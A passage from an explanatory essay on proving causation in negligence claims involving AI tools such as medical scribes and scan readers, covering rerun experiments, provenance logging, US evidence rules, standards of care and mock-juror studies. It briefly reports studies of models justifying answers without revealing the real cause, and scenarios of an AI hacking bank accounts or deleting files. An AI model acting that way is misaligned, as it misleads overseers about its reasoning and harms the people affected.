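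Software that claims to detect AI-written text is weaker evidence. OpenAI withdrew its detector in 2023 because of its low accuracy. In the company's tests, it had caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. If AI wrote 200 of 1,000 filings, a detector with those rates would flag 52 of those 200 and 72 of the 800 that people wrote, so a flagged filing would more likely than not be human work. The same year, Stanford researchers found that seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, more than half of a set of English essays by non-native speakers, so a flag is weak evidence against a translator who is not a native English speaker.

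Newer AI-text detectors do better on long, unedited passages, but professional work is often short, full of standard phrases and edited by several people. Even a perfect detector would show only that AI wrote the passage, and the wrong fact could still have come from the user's prompt.

### Re-running the model as an experiment

Rerunning the system once on the same input proves little about where the error came from, whether or not the mistake recurs, because a language model can give a different answer each time.

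Language models normally pick each word at random from the likely candidates, and a setting called temperature controls how often they pick less likely ones. At a temperature of zero, the model should always pick the most likely word, but its answers can still vary. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size can alter the rounding in the arithmetic enough to change which of two almost equally likely words ranks first. In 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. Outputs also depend on text the user may never see, such as the system prompt and any documents the tool looked up.

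It is a more serious problem if the developer has updated the AI since the appointment, because a rerun then tests a different version. The new version may get the note right because the developer fixed the fault, or get it wrong for a new reason. If the developer has retired the old version, only the developer may still be able to run it.

Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) propose in *HANSARD* that deployers prepare for this by saving a "determinism capsule": the random seed and sampling settings, a digital fingerprint of the model version, and every response the model received from outside tools. They accept that the capsule may not work for a closed commercial model whose developer changes it without notice. In that case they would make no causal claim, because any error rate from the rerun could be meaningless.

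If the right version of the scribe is available, an expert can estimate its error rate by running it many times on the same transcript. In an invented example, the expert runs the allergy transcript 200 times, and 46 of the notes list a penicillin allergy. The estimated error rate for that transcript is 23%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 17% to 29%. This shows what that version tends to do with the transcript, but not what it did on the morning of the appointment.

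An error rate well below half can still meet the "more likely than not" standard, because the court is comparing explanations for an error that did happen. Suppose there is no log of the draft, and that doctors wrongly add an allergy to one note in 1,000. The chance that the scribe got the note wrong from this transcript is 23%. The chance that the scribe got it right and the doctor then added the allergy is 77% of 0.1%, or about 0.08%, so the scribe is by far the more likely source.

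If none of the 200 runs contains the error, the result is harder to interpret. The true rate is probably below about 1.5%, but it may not be zero. A scribe that makes this mistake once in 1,000 notes would get through 200 runs without it about 82% of the time, and a busy hospital group could produce 1,000 notes in a morning.

The expert can also change one thing at a time. If replacing the patient's words, "penicillin, no, no allergy", with "I am not allergic to penicillin" reduces the error rate from 23% to 1%, the original phrasing explains most of the failures. For a chatbot, the expert might compare the lawyer's leading question with a neutral one to help show whether the user or the model contributed more to the wrong answer.

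These tests are easy to rig. A party can keep running the model until it fails, or until it succeeds, and show the court only that output. It is safer for both sides to agree in advance on the version, settings, input and number of runs, and to keep every result. In US federal courts, an expert who testifies must generally disclose the facts and data they considered, which should include unfavorable runs. Tests that lawyers run privately may stay hidden, as the prompts in *Tremblay* did.

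### Designing systems that keep better evidence

Several proposals from 2026 would have AI systems collect evidence about causes while they work. The proposals are meant for AI agents, but an AI scribe that transcribes, summarises and then updates an allergy list raises many of the same problems.

One common safeguard is a tamper-evident log, in which each entry contains a short fingerprint, known as a hash, computed from the entry before it. Anyone who alters an old entry breaks the chain, and an auditor can see where. An unbroken chain shows that nobody has changed the entries, but not that every event was recorded. For example, an unbroken log from the scribe would not show that the doctor had also pasted the transcript into a chatbot on her phone.

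HANSARD, a design intended to narrow that gap, would place recorders outside the agents' control to log when an agent calls a model, uses a tool, sends a message to another agent, writes to memory or delegates a task. Each recorder would number its entries, so a deleted entry would leave a hole in the sequence. The recorders would still miss anything that happens outside the channels they cover, including on the doctor's phone.

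Sardianos and colleagues also limit what an investigator may conclude from each level of evidence. A plausible account based on ordinary logs supports only a hypothesis. A sealed record, with proof that it is complete, supports a description of what happened. A claim about causation also requires replay experiments, and naming a responsible party requires confirmation from independent recorders at another organisation. Almost no hospital or law firm could meet the higher levels today. Civil courts require much less and can infer causation from circumstantial evidence, so a low grade on this scale should not by itself defeat a claim.

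HANSARD measures causation with a statistical version of the but-for test. The effect of a component X, written v(X), is the probability of the harm in replays with every component in place, minus its probability when the investigator removes X. This measure fails when components duplicate each other. If two agents independently add the false allergy to the record, removing either one changes nothing, so each has an effect of 0, although removing both would prevent the harm.

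To detect such cases, the designers compare the effect of removing all the agents, v(all), with the sum of their individual effects:

ρ = (v(all) − sum of individual effects) / v(all)

With the two duplicate agents, ρ is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, which means that the agents together caused the harm although neither was decisive alone. If the agents had worked in sequence and removing either would have prevented the error, ρ would be (1 − 2)/1 = −1. A claimant could use a high value to answer a developer who says that its component made no difference, and it would interest anyone who favours basing liability on the interaction between people and systems. But nobody has built HANSARD, and its designers have not yet established when a replay is valid or whether recording at all five points is affordable.

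Hu, Huang and colleagues argue in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) that raw logs cannot show cause unless developers plan for it. Before a system is deployed, developers would document which components depend on which, who maintains each one, and what harm each party could reasonably have foreseen. The researchers tested one part of the idea by training monitors on records from four sets of agent tasks. The monitors predicted failure from the early steps of a run much better than chance. In one set of web-browsing tasks, runs that returned to the homepage early had an estimated failure risk of about 86%.

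Hu and colleagues treat this as evidence that software can estimate causes as a system runs. That claim goes beyond the experiment's results, because a warning sign need not be a cause. For example, an agent may go back to the homepage because it is already lost. None of the tests involved a professional who reviewed the output and signed it.

MATRIX, the system Salas built for the supplier test, has had more direct trials. It records which rules and facts each decision relied on, what evidence shows that a task is complete, and which earlier work a later change makes out of date. One trial ran five scenarios three times each. An ordinary document-search system chose the expected action in all 15 runs, but in six of them it cited material that did not govern the decision. Someone checking only the chosen action would miss these citation errors. One version of MATRIX made none, and another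 made two.

The trials were small, and Salas wrote the test material for most of them. A rule for spotting incomplete files failed when Salas tried it on 30 separately prepared files, because it blocked all seven complete files along with the 23 incomplete ones. MATRIX can also faithfully record a bad judgment, such as a model's reliance on the wrong policy. That record may be enough for a claimant, because an expert could then compare the policy with the decision.

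A chatbot asked why it made a mistake will usually offer a reason, but it generates that reason from the conversation and has no memory of the earlier computation. Reasons a model gives with its original answer are also unreliable. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues arranged sample questions so that the correct answer was always "A". Models then tended to choose "A" for new questions and justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. HANSARD would keep a model's explanation in the file but give it no weight as evidence of cause.

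### Getting the evidence into a US court

In US federal courts, the claimant must show that a record, such as a log, is authentic and, if she relies on expert opinion, that the opinion is reliable. Federal Rule of Evidence 901 sets a low bar for authenticity. The claimant needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that the log is what she says it is. A hospital records manager could testify to that, or a qualified person could certify the log in writing under Rule 902(13).

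Rule 901(b)(9) offers another way to authenticate the output of a process or system, through evidence that describes the process and shows that it "produces an accurate result". Critics say this wording confuses authenticity with reliability. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* describes a memo warning the federal rules committee that abolishing the provision could make it harder to authenticate simple machine records.

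The purpose of the evidence affects what a party must show. A patient who offers the scribe's draft wants to prove that the scribe wrote that she has an allergy, not that she has one. She therefore has to show that the log captured the output correctly, but not that the scribe is reliable, since its unreliability is part of her case. By contrast, if the patient with the missed bleed ran her scan through a second AI tool and offered its result as proof that the bleed was visible, the court would need a reason to trust that tool.

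Rule 702 governs expert testimony. The party offering an expert must show that it is more likely than not that:

- the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it is the product of reliable principles and methods;
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), judges can also consider whether anyone has tested the method, what its known error rate is and whether other specialists accept it. An expert who ran the correct version of the scribe 200 times under an agreed protocol has a good chance of satisfying Rule 702. An expert who queried the current version once would struggle to satisfy the rule, especially its requirement about applying the method to the facts.

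According to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), Rule 702 does not clearly apply when nobody offers an expert and AI output reaches the court directly or through a witness who merely "pressed the button". The committee, chaired by Judge Jesse Furman, drafts changes to the federal evidence rules. It proposed a new Rule 707, which would apply Rule 702's standards to such output. The original text, reproduced in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, covered "machine-generated evidence" but exempted basic scientific instruments.

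Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026), the public comment period ran from August 2025 to February 2026, and the committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. Some commenters saw no problem to solve yet. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said that courts were already seeing AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

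In May 2026 the committee revised the draft but decided not to send it forward. The new version refers to "artificial intelligence" and would require advance notice to the other side. Ordinarily, an expert would also have to explain how the system reliably produced the output, though in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee's parent body sent the proposal back for more study in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

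The draft is still a useful checklist. Its explanatory note lists what judges should consider: what records the system keeps, what it deletes, whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether anyone tested the system in conditions similar to those in the case. A judge applying Rule 702 can already ask the same questions.

Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) summarises the law professor Jeffrey Bellin's proposal to treat AI statements as hearsay, the category that generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them. Hearsay rules restrict statements offered to prove that what they say is true, so an AI scribe's draft should still be admissible to show what the scribe wrote. The rules would be an obstacle for a witness who wanted to prove a radiologist's mistake by testifying that "ChatGPT told me the radiologist missed a bleed".

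Either side may also claim that a record is fake. A hospital might say that a patient faked a screenshot of a chatbot conversation, or a patient might say that the hospital altered the scribe's audio. Under the committee's working draft of another rule, 901(c), the challenger would have to produce enough evidence to support a finding that generative AI fabricated the item. The party relying on the item would then have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not authentic.

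The committee has not approved that draft either, partly because the problem seems rare so far. In *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, Brinsa (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 federal judges who answered a survey had seen a litigant challenge a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake. Undetected fakes would not appear in that count. Brinsa also lists signs of fabrication that the committee's reporter has suggested, including missing metadata, inconsistent time stamps and a missing original file. A claimant relying on a chatbot conversation should therefore export it from the account and keep the original file, because a screenshot has little history to check.

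State courts can apply different tests. New York, for example, asks whether specialists generally accept a new scientific method. English civil courts are less concerned with keeping evidence out, since a judge usually decides the case without a jury and hearsay is generally admissible. But a party needs the court's permission to use an expert. English courts have also traditionally presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence otherwise. The Post Office scandal, in which courts convicted branch managers based on evidence from faulty accounting software, showed how dangerous that presumption can be for someone who has no access to the system's records.

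## Deciding what a careful professional would have done

Suppose the log shows that the scan tool wrongly marked the images as normal and that the radiologist's report repeated the mistake. The patient must identify what the radiologist did carelessly before a court can decide whether it caused her brain damage. The but-for test compares what happened with what would have happened if the radiologist had been careful, so the court must first know what the standard of care required. A professional can be careless with an AI tool in several ways, and the same patient may win on one allegation and lose on another.

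### Four alleged failures and their comparison cases

*Legal statement on liability for AI harms* (Hughes-Williams and Brain, 2026) lists allegations against professionals, including using an unsuitable model, failing to validate its output and failing to use AI at all. A professional may also override an output that was correct. Each allegation leads to a different comparison case for the scan.

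| Alleged failure | Comparison case | What the patient has to show | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using an unsuitable tool | The radiologist has a suitable tool, or none | The bleed would then probably have come to light | Suitable tools miss bleeds like this one too |
| Failing to check the output | The radiologist has the same tool but reads the images properly | A careful reading would probably have found the bleed | The bleed was too faint to see |
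| Overriding a correct output | The radiologist gives the tool's warning proper weight | A proper second look would probably have led to a correct report or another scan | Most warnings are false, and a careful radiologist would have dismissed this one |
| Not using AI at all | The radiologist uses a tool that competent colleagues use | The tool would probably have flagged the bleed, and the flag would have changed the report | The tool would have missed it |

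If only 2 in 10 careful radiologists would have spotted a faint bleed unaided, an allegation that the radiologist failed to check the AI tool's output fails on causation, because a proper check would probably have missed the bleed too. But suppose the developer's instructions ruled out using the tool with the hospital's older scanners, and a rival tool designed for those scanners flags 9 in 10 bleeds this faint. If a careful hospital would have bought the rival tool, the patient has a good case. If a careful hospital would have switched the original tool off and used none, she loses, because a radiologist reading the scan unaided would probably have missed the bleed.

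Some breaches rarely cause loss. Mandagere reports the UK Legal Statement's example of a lawyer who uses AI to assess the prospects of a claim without telling the client, which is likely to be a breach. The lawyer's silence made a difference only if a client who knew would have objected and a human assessment would have been better. A solicitor who types confidential information into an insecure chatbot is also likely to be in breach, but that breach does not explain a wrong date in the filing.

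### The standard of care in England and the United States

The English test comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). Mr Bolam fractured his hips during electroconvulsive therapy, which the hospital gave him without muscle relaxants. Doctors at the time disagreed about whether to use the drugs, and the jury found for the hospital. Legal Futures' *The evolving standard* states the rule that professionals are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of professional opinion accepts as proper. This holds even if a larger body of opinion would have done something else.

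*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) added that expert opinion supporting a practice must withstand logical analysis. A judge can therefore reject a common practice if the experts cannot give a defensible reason for it, although the House of Lords expected this to be rare.

*Bolitho* also concerned what would have happened without the negligence. A two-year-old boy suffered brain damage when his breathing failed in hospital, after a doctor had negligently not come to see him. The doctor said her absence made no difference because she would not have put a tube into his airway even if she had come. The Lords held that the court also had to ask whether leaving him without a tube would have been negligent. The family lost because responsible experts supported not using one. By the same reasoning, a radiologist who failed to use a suitable tool cannot escape liability by saying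 "I would have ignored its warning anyway" if ignoring it would have been careless.

Mills & Reeve expect courts to ask whether a doctor's decision to rely on an AI tool, or to reject its output, was logical and one that a responsible body of medical opinion would support. This test could be hard to apply to a tool that had been out for only six months, because the only doctors with an opinion on it may be its early adopters.

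With a scan, the court must also decide what was visible, which expert opinion alone cannot settle. In *Penney v East Kent Health Authority* (1999), screeners had reported cervical smears as negative in women who later developed cancer. The court asked what was on the slides, whether a careful screener could have failed to see it, and whether a competent screener who did see it could have called the slide negative. The judge had to decide the first question as a matter of fact, even though the experts disagreed.

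The same approach works for a scan that an AI tool has marked as normal. If a bleed was visible on the scan, a defence expert has to explain why a careful radiologist might have missed it. The fact that the software also missed it is only part of an explanation.

A radiologist who uses a tool that checks for only one condition must still review the whole image. In *KJY v University College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust* (2023), deputy judge Dias considered a claim about a baby's hip abnormality. Doctors had ordered the baby's X-rays to look for a bowel problem. According to CMS's *A warning to those reporting on diagnostic imaging*, the court rejected any suggestion that the radiologist need not review the whole image. A radiologist whose software looks only for bleeding would presumably risk liability for missing a tumour on the same scan.

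American courts traditionally judge professionals by what is customary. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) describe the usual rule as requiring the skill and knowledge that other physicians normally have, and note that some states have moved to a "reasonable physician" standard. Each side normally calls its own medical experts, and the jury decides whom to believe. In England, a judge who finds that a responsible and logical body of opinion supports the doctor must dismiss the claim, even if the judge finds the other side's expert more impressive. Some American states have a similar rule for doctors who follow a respected minority practice, but in other states juries are freer to prefer one expert over another.

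### Due diligence, understanding and oversight

According to Clyde & Co, paragraph 62 of the Legal Statement says courts will need expert evidence of what a reasonable professional should have done in the particular task. Reasonable care is "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific", and regulators' guidance will form part of the assessment. Professionals who do not understand a tool well enough will find it harder to argue that they used it with reasonable care.

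Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* quotes several more specific expectations. Professionals should carry out due diligence on a system before relying on it for client work, especially if the product is new or its provider has no track record. They should be able to explain to clients at least broadly how it works, and should ensure that someone has tested it enough to show that it suits the task. A professional who does not oversee the system's outputs is "likely to be found negligent", and oversight may include checking for errors and bias.

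A failure of due diligence may be easy to prove but hard to connect to the harm. Suppose a hospital bought the scan tool without reading the validation report. If the report said the tool catches 95% of bleeds, a careful hospital would probably have bought it too, and the patient would have got the same wrong result. The breach matters if the report contained a warning that would have changed what the hospital did, such as poor results on faint bleeds.

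A failure to check leads more directly to the error. The Legal Statement's example, which Hughes-Williams and Brain repeat, is a barrister who files submissions containing authorities that the AI invented. The barrister is in breach. In the comparison case, the barrister looks up each citation and removes the false ones. Whether the client would then have won is a separate question. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the taskforce's chair, tells lawyers to keep a clear audit trail of their checks. A lawyer without one may have trouble proving that they checked.

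### When not using AI is negligent

The Legal Statement's most discussed passage says that professionals can be negligent for failing to use AI. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* gives its three examples:

- a radiologist does not use an AI system that is extremely effective at finding cancerous tumours and was available at a reasonable cost;
- an auditor does not use AI to look for fraud among a very large number of similar transactions, where people could not practically review each one;
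- a solicitor does not advise a client to consider an AI-assisted tool for reviewing large volumes of documents.

Clyde & Co connect the radiologist example in paragraph 67 with *Bolitho*, because even if many radiologists don't use the system, their reasons might not withstand logical analysis. The standard is that of a reasonable professional of similar rank or specialism, so a small practice may not have to match a teaching hospital. Hughes-Williams and Brain point out that firms differ widely in resources and support, which makes it hard to say when using a tool has become the norm.

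American courts have faced the same problem with older technology. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed storm warnings and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios, but the court found the tugs unseaworthy, reasoning that an entire trade may be too slow to adopt a useful device. In medicine, custom has usually set the standard. A well-known exception is *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which Washington's Supreme Court held eye doctors liable for not giving a woman in her early thirties a simple glaucoma test, although the profession did not routinely test people under 40.

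*Bolam* makes it difficult, for now, to win most claims that a professional was negligent in not using an AI tool. The defendant needs to show only that a responsible body of colleagues also works without the tool and has sensible reasons for doing so, such as false alarms, cost or weak evidence on local patients. The claim becomes stronger once most departments have adopted the tool and the remaining objections are no longer sensible.

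Proving causation is also difficult. In the solicitor example, the breach is failing to advise the client to consider a tool, so the client must show that they would have agreed to pay for it and that it would have found the document that mattered. A patient can at least ask an expert to run the tool on the stored scan. If the tool flags the bleed, that helps her case, provided the expert uses the version on sale at the time.

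*Algorithmic Authority and the Clinical Standard of Care* (2026) describes the result as dual exposure, in which doctors may be liable both for relying on a wrong recommendation and for not using an accurate tool. It links this to a wider "doctrinal collapse", in which the boundaries between malpractice, an employer's liability and product liability break down. That seems too strong, because a court can still ask separately whether the doctor was careless, whether the hospital is responsible for the doctor and whether the product was defective, although the facts may be harder to establish. The two risks also don't conflict, since a radiologist can use a good tool and still read the scan carefully. The hospital usually decides whether to buy the tool anyway.

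### When reliance was reasonable but the output was wrong

The hardest case for a patient is one in which everybody behaved sensibly. Suppose the hospital tested the scan tool on its own patients and found that it missed 2 in 100 bleeds. The hospital trained its staff and used the tool as the developer intended. The radiologist looked at the images for four minutes, saw no bleed, then opened the tool's result, which was "normal", and signed the report. At trial, the experts agree that the bleed is visible in hindsight but that many careful radiologists would have missed it.

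The patient may be able to prove that the AI erred and that the delay injured her. She might also have evidence that the radiologist had doubts about one image and that the tool's result settled them. None of this establishes a breach by the radiologist, because the tool was suitable, the radiologist checked the images, there was no correct warning to override, and the hospital was using AI. A careful radiologist would have done the same, so the malpractice claim fails before the court reaches causation.

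Her lawyer would therefore look for an earlier or less obvious failure. If the developer had written to the hospital a month earlier about missed bleeds near the base of the skull, the alleged breach might be continuing to use the tool as before, and the comparison case would begin on the day the letter arrived. If nobody had ever measured the tool's miss rate, the lawyer could argue under *Bolitho* that trusting a "normal" result was illogical, even if many hospitals did so. If both arguments fail, the remaining options are a claim against the developer or a claim against the hospital for breaching its own duty.

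Relying on an unchecked AI output should be reasonable most often where checking it is almost as hard as producing it. A lawyer can look up a citation in a minute or two, so relying on an unchecked one is rarely reasonable. A radiologist can at least look at the scan. A doctor whose software predicts a dangerous infection from hundreds of measurements may have no practical way to verify the prediction. The best evidence of care may then be that the hospital tested the software and the doctor examined the patient.

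### How mock jurors judge a radiologist who disagrees with AI

With so few verdicts, the best evidence of how people apply these standards comes from experiments. One is the stroke-patient study already mentioned, which Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Its 1,334 participants read about a radiologist who had missed either the brain bleed or an abnormality in a patient's chest, and decided whether the radiologist was liable. One group heard nothing about AI. For the other four, the researchers varied whether the AI had found the abnormality and whether participants learned its error rates.

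In the brain-bleed case, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had not reported it. That share fell to 50.0% when the AI had also missed the bleed. Without any AI, it was just over 56%, according to Brown University. Compared with no AI, a correct warning therefore raised the share by about 17 percentage points, while a shared miss lowered it by about 6.

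Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rates. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, support for the patient fell from half to about a third once participants learned the tool's false omission rate, the share of its "normal" results that are wrong. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic and become more sympathetic to doctors when they learn that it makes mistakes. That explanation fits a radiologist who contradicted the AI better than one who agreed with it, because someone who believed the tool was infallible should already have thought it reasonable to agree. A low false omission rate may instead have persuaded participants that trusting a "normal" result was sensible.

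Which error rate is useful depends on whether the radiologist accepted or dismissed the tool's result. The invented tool described earlier flags 9 of the 10 bleeds in 1,000 scans, along with 99 normal scans. Of the 892 scans it marks as normal, one has a bleed, a false omission rate of about 0.1%. This low rate helps a radiologist who agreed with a wrong "normal". A radiologist who dismissed a correct warning would want the jury to hear that 99 of the tool's 108 warnings, or about 92%, are false.

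*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a 2026 study by the same research group, tested whether the order of work matters. Its 282 participants read about a patient with stroke symptoms. The AI correctly flagged a bleed, but the radiologist reported none, and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then with it, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times.

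After a single reading, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) after a double reading. The difference is about 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 33). AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the double-reading figure is close to the earlier result for a radiologist who used no AI. Nobody has shown that a second reading helps when the AI misses the bleed.

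A second reading takes time and did not help the patient in this scenario, though it may look like independent thought. The researchers also worry that radiologists might do the opposite and stop disagreeing with AI. One of them, Grayson Baird, warns in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that patients would then face anxiety and unnecessary follow-up tests.

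These were short online scenarios. Participants did not hear rival experts or deliberate with other jurors, either of which might weaken the effect of a single striking fact such as a correct AI warning.

### Whether medical experts judge differently from jurors

In an older experiment, from March 2020, Tobia and colleagues asked a sample of US adults about a doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. The analysis covered 1,356 participants, who rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

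However, the American use of juries is unusual. In Germany, judges decide malpractice cases and rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians, who played court experts (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026).

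The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received. The last two rows show how much more reasonable the decision seemed, on average, when the AI had recommended that dose and when the dose was standard.

| | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
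| Nonstandard dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Average gain from the AI's support | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Average gain from a standard dose | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

(The article prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

Tobia and colleagues concluded that people weigh both factors, and Tacconelli and colleagues found the same general pattern in all three groups they studied. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, participants rated accepting and rejecting its advice similarly. This counts against a common prediction that malpractice law will punish doctors for following unorthodox AI advice.

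The US pattern held, but the AI's support had only about a third as much effect in 2023 as in 2020. Slightly different wording and a different recruitment panel may explain some of that drop. The German physicians gave the doctor higher ratings overall, which might suggest that court experts are more forgiving of colleagues than jurors are. The claim that the physicians weighed both factors is less certain, because their preference for the standard dose was small enough to be due to chance. With only 248 physicians, the study could easily have missed a real preference.

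The physicians also came from four academic hospitals, and many may never have advised a court. A rating of 5 does not correspond to a particular verdict. The study supports the modest conclusion that both physicians and the public tend to see a doctor who departs from AI advice as less reasonable than one who gives the same treatment with the AI's support.

### Why these experiments reveal little about causation

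In most of these studies, participants were not asked to judge causation. Tacconelli and colleagues told participants that the treatment had caused the patient's decline and that only the doctor's conduct was in dispute. In the double-reading study, participants judged whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and the missed bleed led to the same injury in both versions. The 22-point gap therefore measures how differently people judged the radiologist's care and does not show whether a different report would have saved the patient.

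People may also assign fault in ways the law does not allow. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 199 US adults descriptions of accidents involving generative AI, such as an AI system deleting a company's files. None of the scenarios was a professional negligence claim. Participants divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI itself, then divided it again after learning that an AI cannot legally be at fault.

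About 36% of participants blamed the AI at least once. In 71 of the 97 answers that blamed it, some of the AI's share of the blame later moved to the user, the victim or both instead of all going to the deployer. Much of this happened because everyone's share grew in proportion, but in 26 answers the user's or victim's share grew by more than that. In a malpractice trial the professional is the user, so a radiologist might end up with some of the blame that jurors would have liked to give the software.

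*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports how people judged causation in scenarios where a person gives an AI an instruction, the AI hacks bank accounts, and customers lose money. When the person had asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, participants in the first study rated the AI's causal role at 80 out of 100 and the person's at 42. When the person had ordered the hacking, participants in a later study rated the person's causal role at 82 and the AI's at 62.

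The researchers also asked how likely the loss would have been without the person and without the AI, which is close to the but-for question. Where the person had ordered the hacking, participants gave similar answers for both, yet still called the person the greater cause. Their causal ratings evidently depended on more than whether the loss would have happened anyway, perhaps including who was in control. A jury that blames the radiologist more than the software may be doing the same thing, even if it believes the patient would have avoided injury if either had caught the bleed.

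## Estimating whether the professional would have made the error anyway

When an AI tool marks images as normal and a radiologist misses a bleed in them, a log may prove that the tool's result came before the radiologist signed the report. But the radiologist might have missed the bleed anyway, since radiologists sometimes miss bleeds unaided. Nobody can repeat the original reading without the tool, but researchers can give the same scans to many radiologists, some with wrong AI advice and some without, and compare how often each group misses the bleeds. Epidemiologists have long used similar comparisons to estimate how likely it is that a chemical caused a particular worker's cancer.

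### The probability of causation

The probability of causation is the chance that a harm which followed an exposure would not have occurred without it. Here the exposure is the wrong AI output and the harm is the missed bleed in the signed report. (Whether a correct report would have prevented the brain damage needs separate proof.) Let P1 be the error rate after wrong AI advice, and P0 the error rate in the comparison case, which for now is a reading with no AI. Under two assumptions:

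probability of causation = (P1 − P0) / P1

In an invented example, 100 radiologists read the scan after the tool has marked it as normal, and 50 miss the bleed. Another 100 read it without the tool, and 20 miss it. About 20 of the 50 misses would have happened anyway, so the tool accounts for the other 30. The probability of causation is 30/50, or 60%, which meets the "more likely than not" standard. The formula divides by P1, the miss rate with the tool, because the court already knows that this radiologist missed the bleed. The 30-percentage-point increase in risk understates the probability that the tool was to blame because it also counts the radiologists who caught the bleed.

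If the rates are 45% and 30% instead, the result is 15/45, or 33%, and the patient falls short.

The first assumption is that the two groups differ only in the advice they received. An experiment can achieve this by assigning radiologists to the groups at random. Groups drawn from hospital records usually don't meet the assumption, because an AI tool tends to fail on faint bleeds, which people also miss. An expert who compares misses on scans the tool got wrong with misses on ordinary scans will blame the tool for some misses caused by the difficulty of the scans.

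Even a good experiment can mislead if its participants differ from the person in the lawsuit. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, imagine a lawsuit over a patient who died after choosing to take a drug. In a randomised experiment, 16 in 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it, so the formula gives only a 12.5% probability that the drug caused the death. But among 2,000 patients who chose for themselves, 2 of the 1,000 users died and 28 of the 1,000 non-users did. The experiment implies that 28 of the 2,000 would have died if nobody had taken the drug. Since 28 non-users did die, no user would have died without the drug, so the drug must have killed both users who died. Tian and Pearl contrived the numbers to make the point, but doctors also choose when to consult a chatbot, and those who do may differ from those who don't.

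### When wrong advice might also prevent errors

The second assumption is that wrong advice never prevents an error. This is usually reasonable, but a radiologist who distrusts the software might look harder at a scan because it was labeled "normal", and a chatbot's wrong diagnosis might remind a doctor of the right one.

If wrong advice rescues some professionals and misleads others, the two error rates show only the net effect. Tian and Pearl worked out how much the rates can still establish. If the groups are comparable, the probability of causation lies between two limits:

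- lower limit: (P1 − P0) / P1, or zero if P0 is larger than P1;
- upper limit: P1 or (1 − P0), whichever is smaller, divided by P1.

| P1 (wrong advice) | P0 (no AI) | Lower limit | Upper limit | Result on these figures alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 60% | 100% | Proved |
| 45% | 30% | 33% | 100% | Neither proved nor refuted |
| 90% | 80% | 11% | 22% | Refuted |
| 100% | 40% | 60% | 60% | Proved |

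The original formula is now the lower limit, so the patient in the first row wins without the second assumption.

The upper limit in the second row is arithmetically possible but far-fetched. It requires that all 45 radiologists who miss the bleed with the tool would have seen it unaided, and that all 30 who would have missed it unaided find it because the tool's "normal" result makes them look more closely. The patient does not need anything so extreme. If the wrong advice caused 23 radiologists to miss the bleed and led 8 others to find it, there would still be 15 extra misses, and the probability of causation would be 23/45, or 51%. Since she bears the burden of proof, she loses unless she has evidence that the wrong advice led some radiologists to find bleeds they would have missed, or other evidence about her own radiologist. But the developer can't claim that the figures show its tool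 made no difference.

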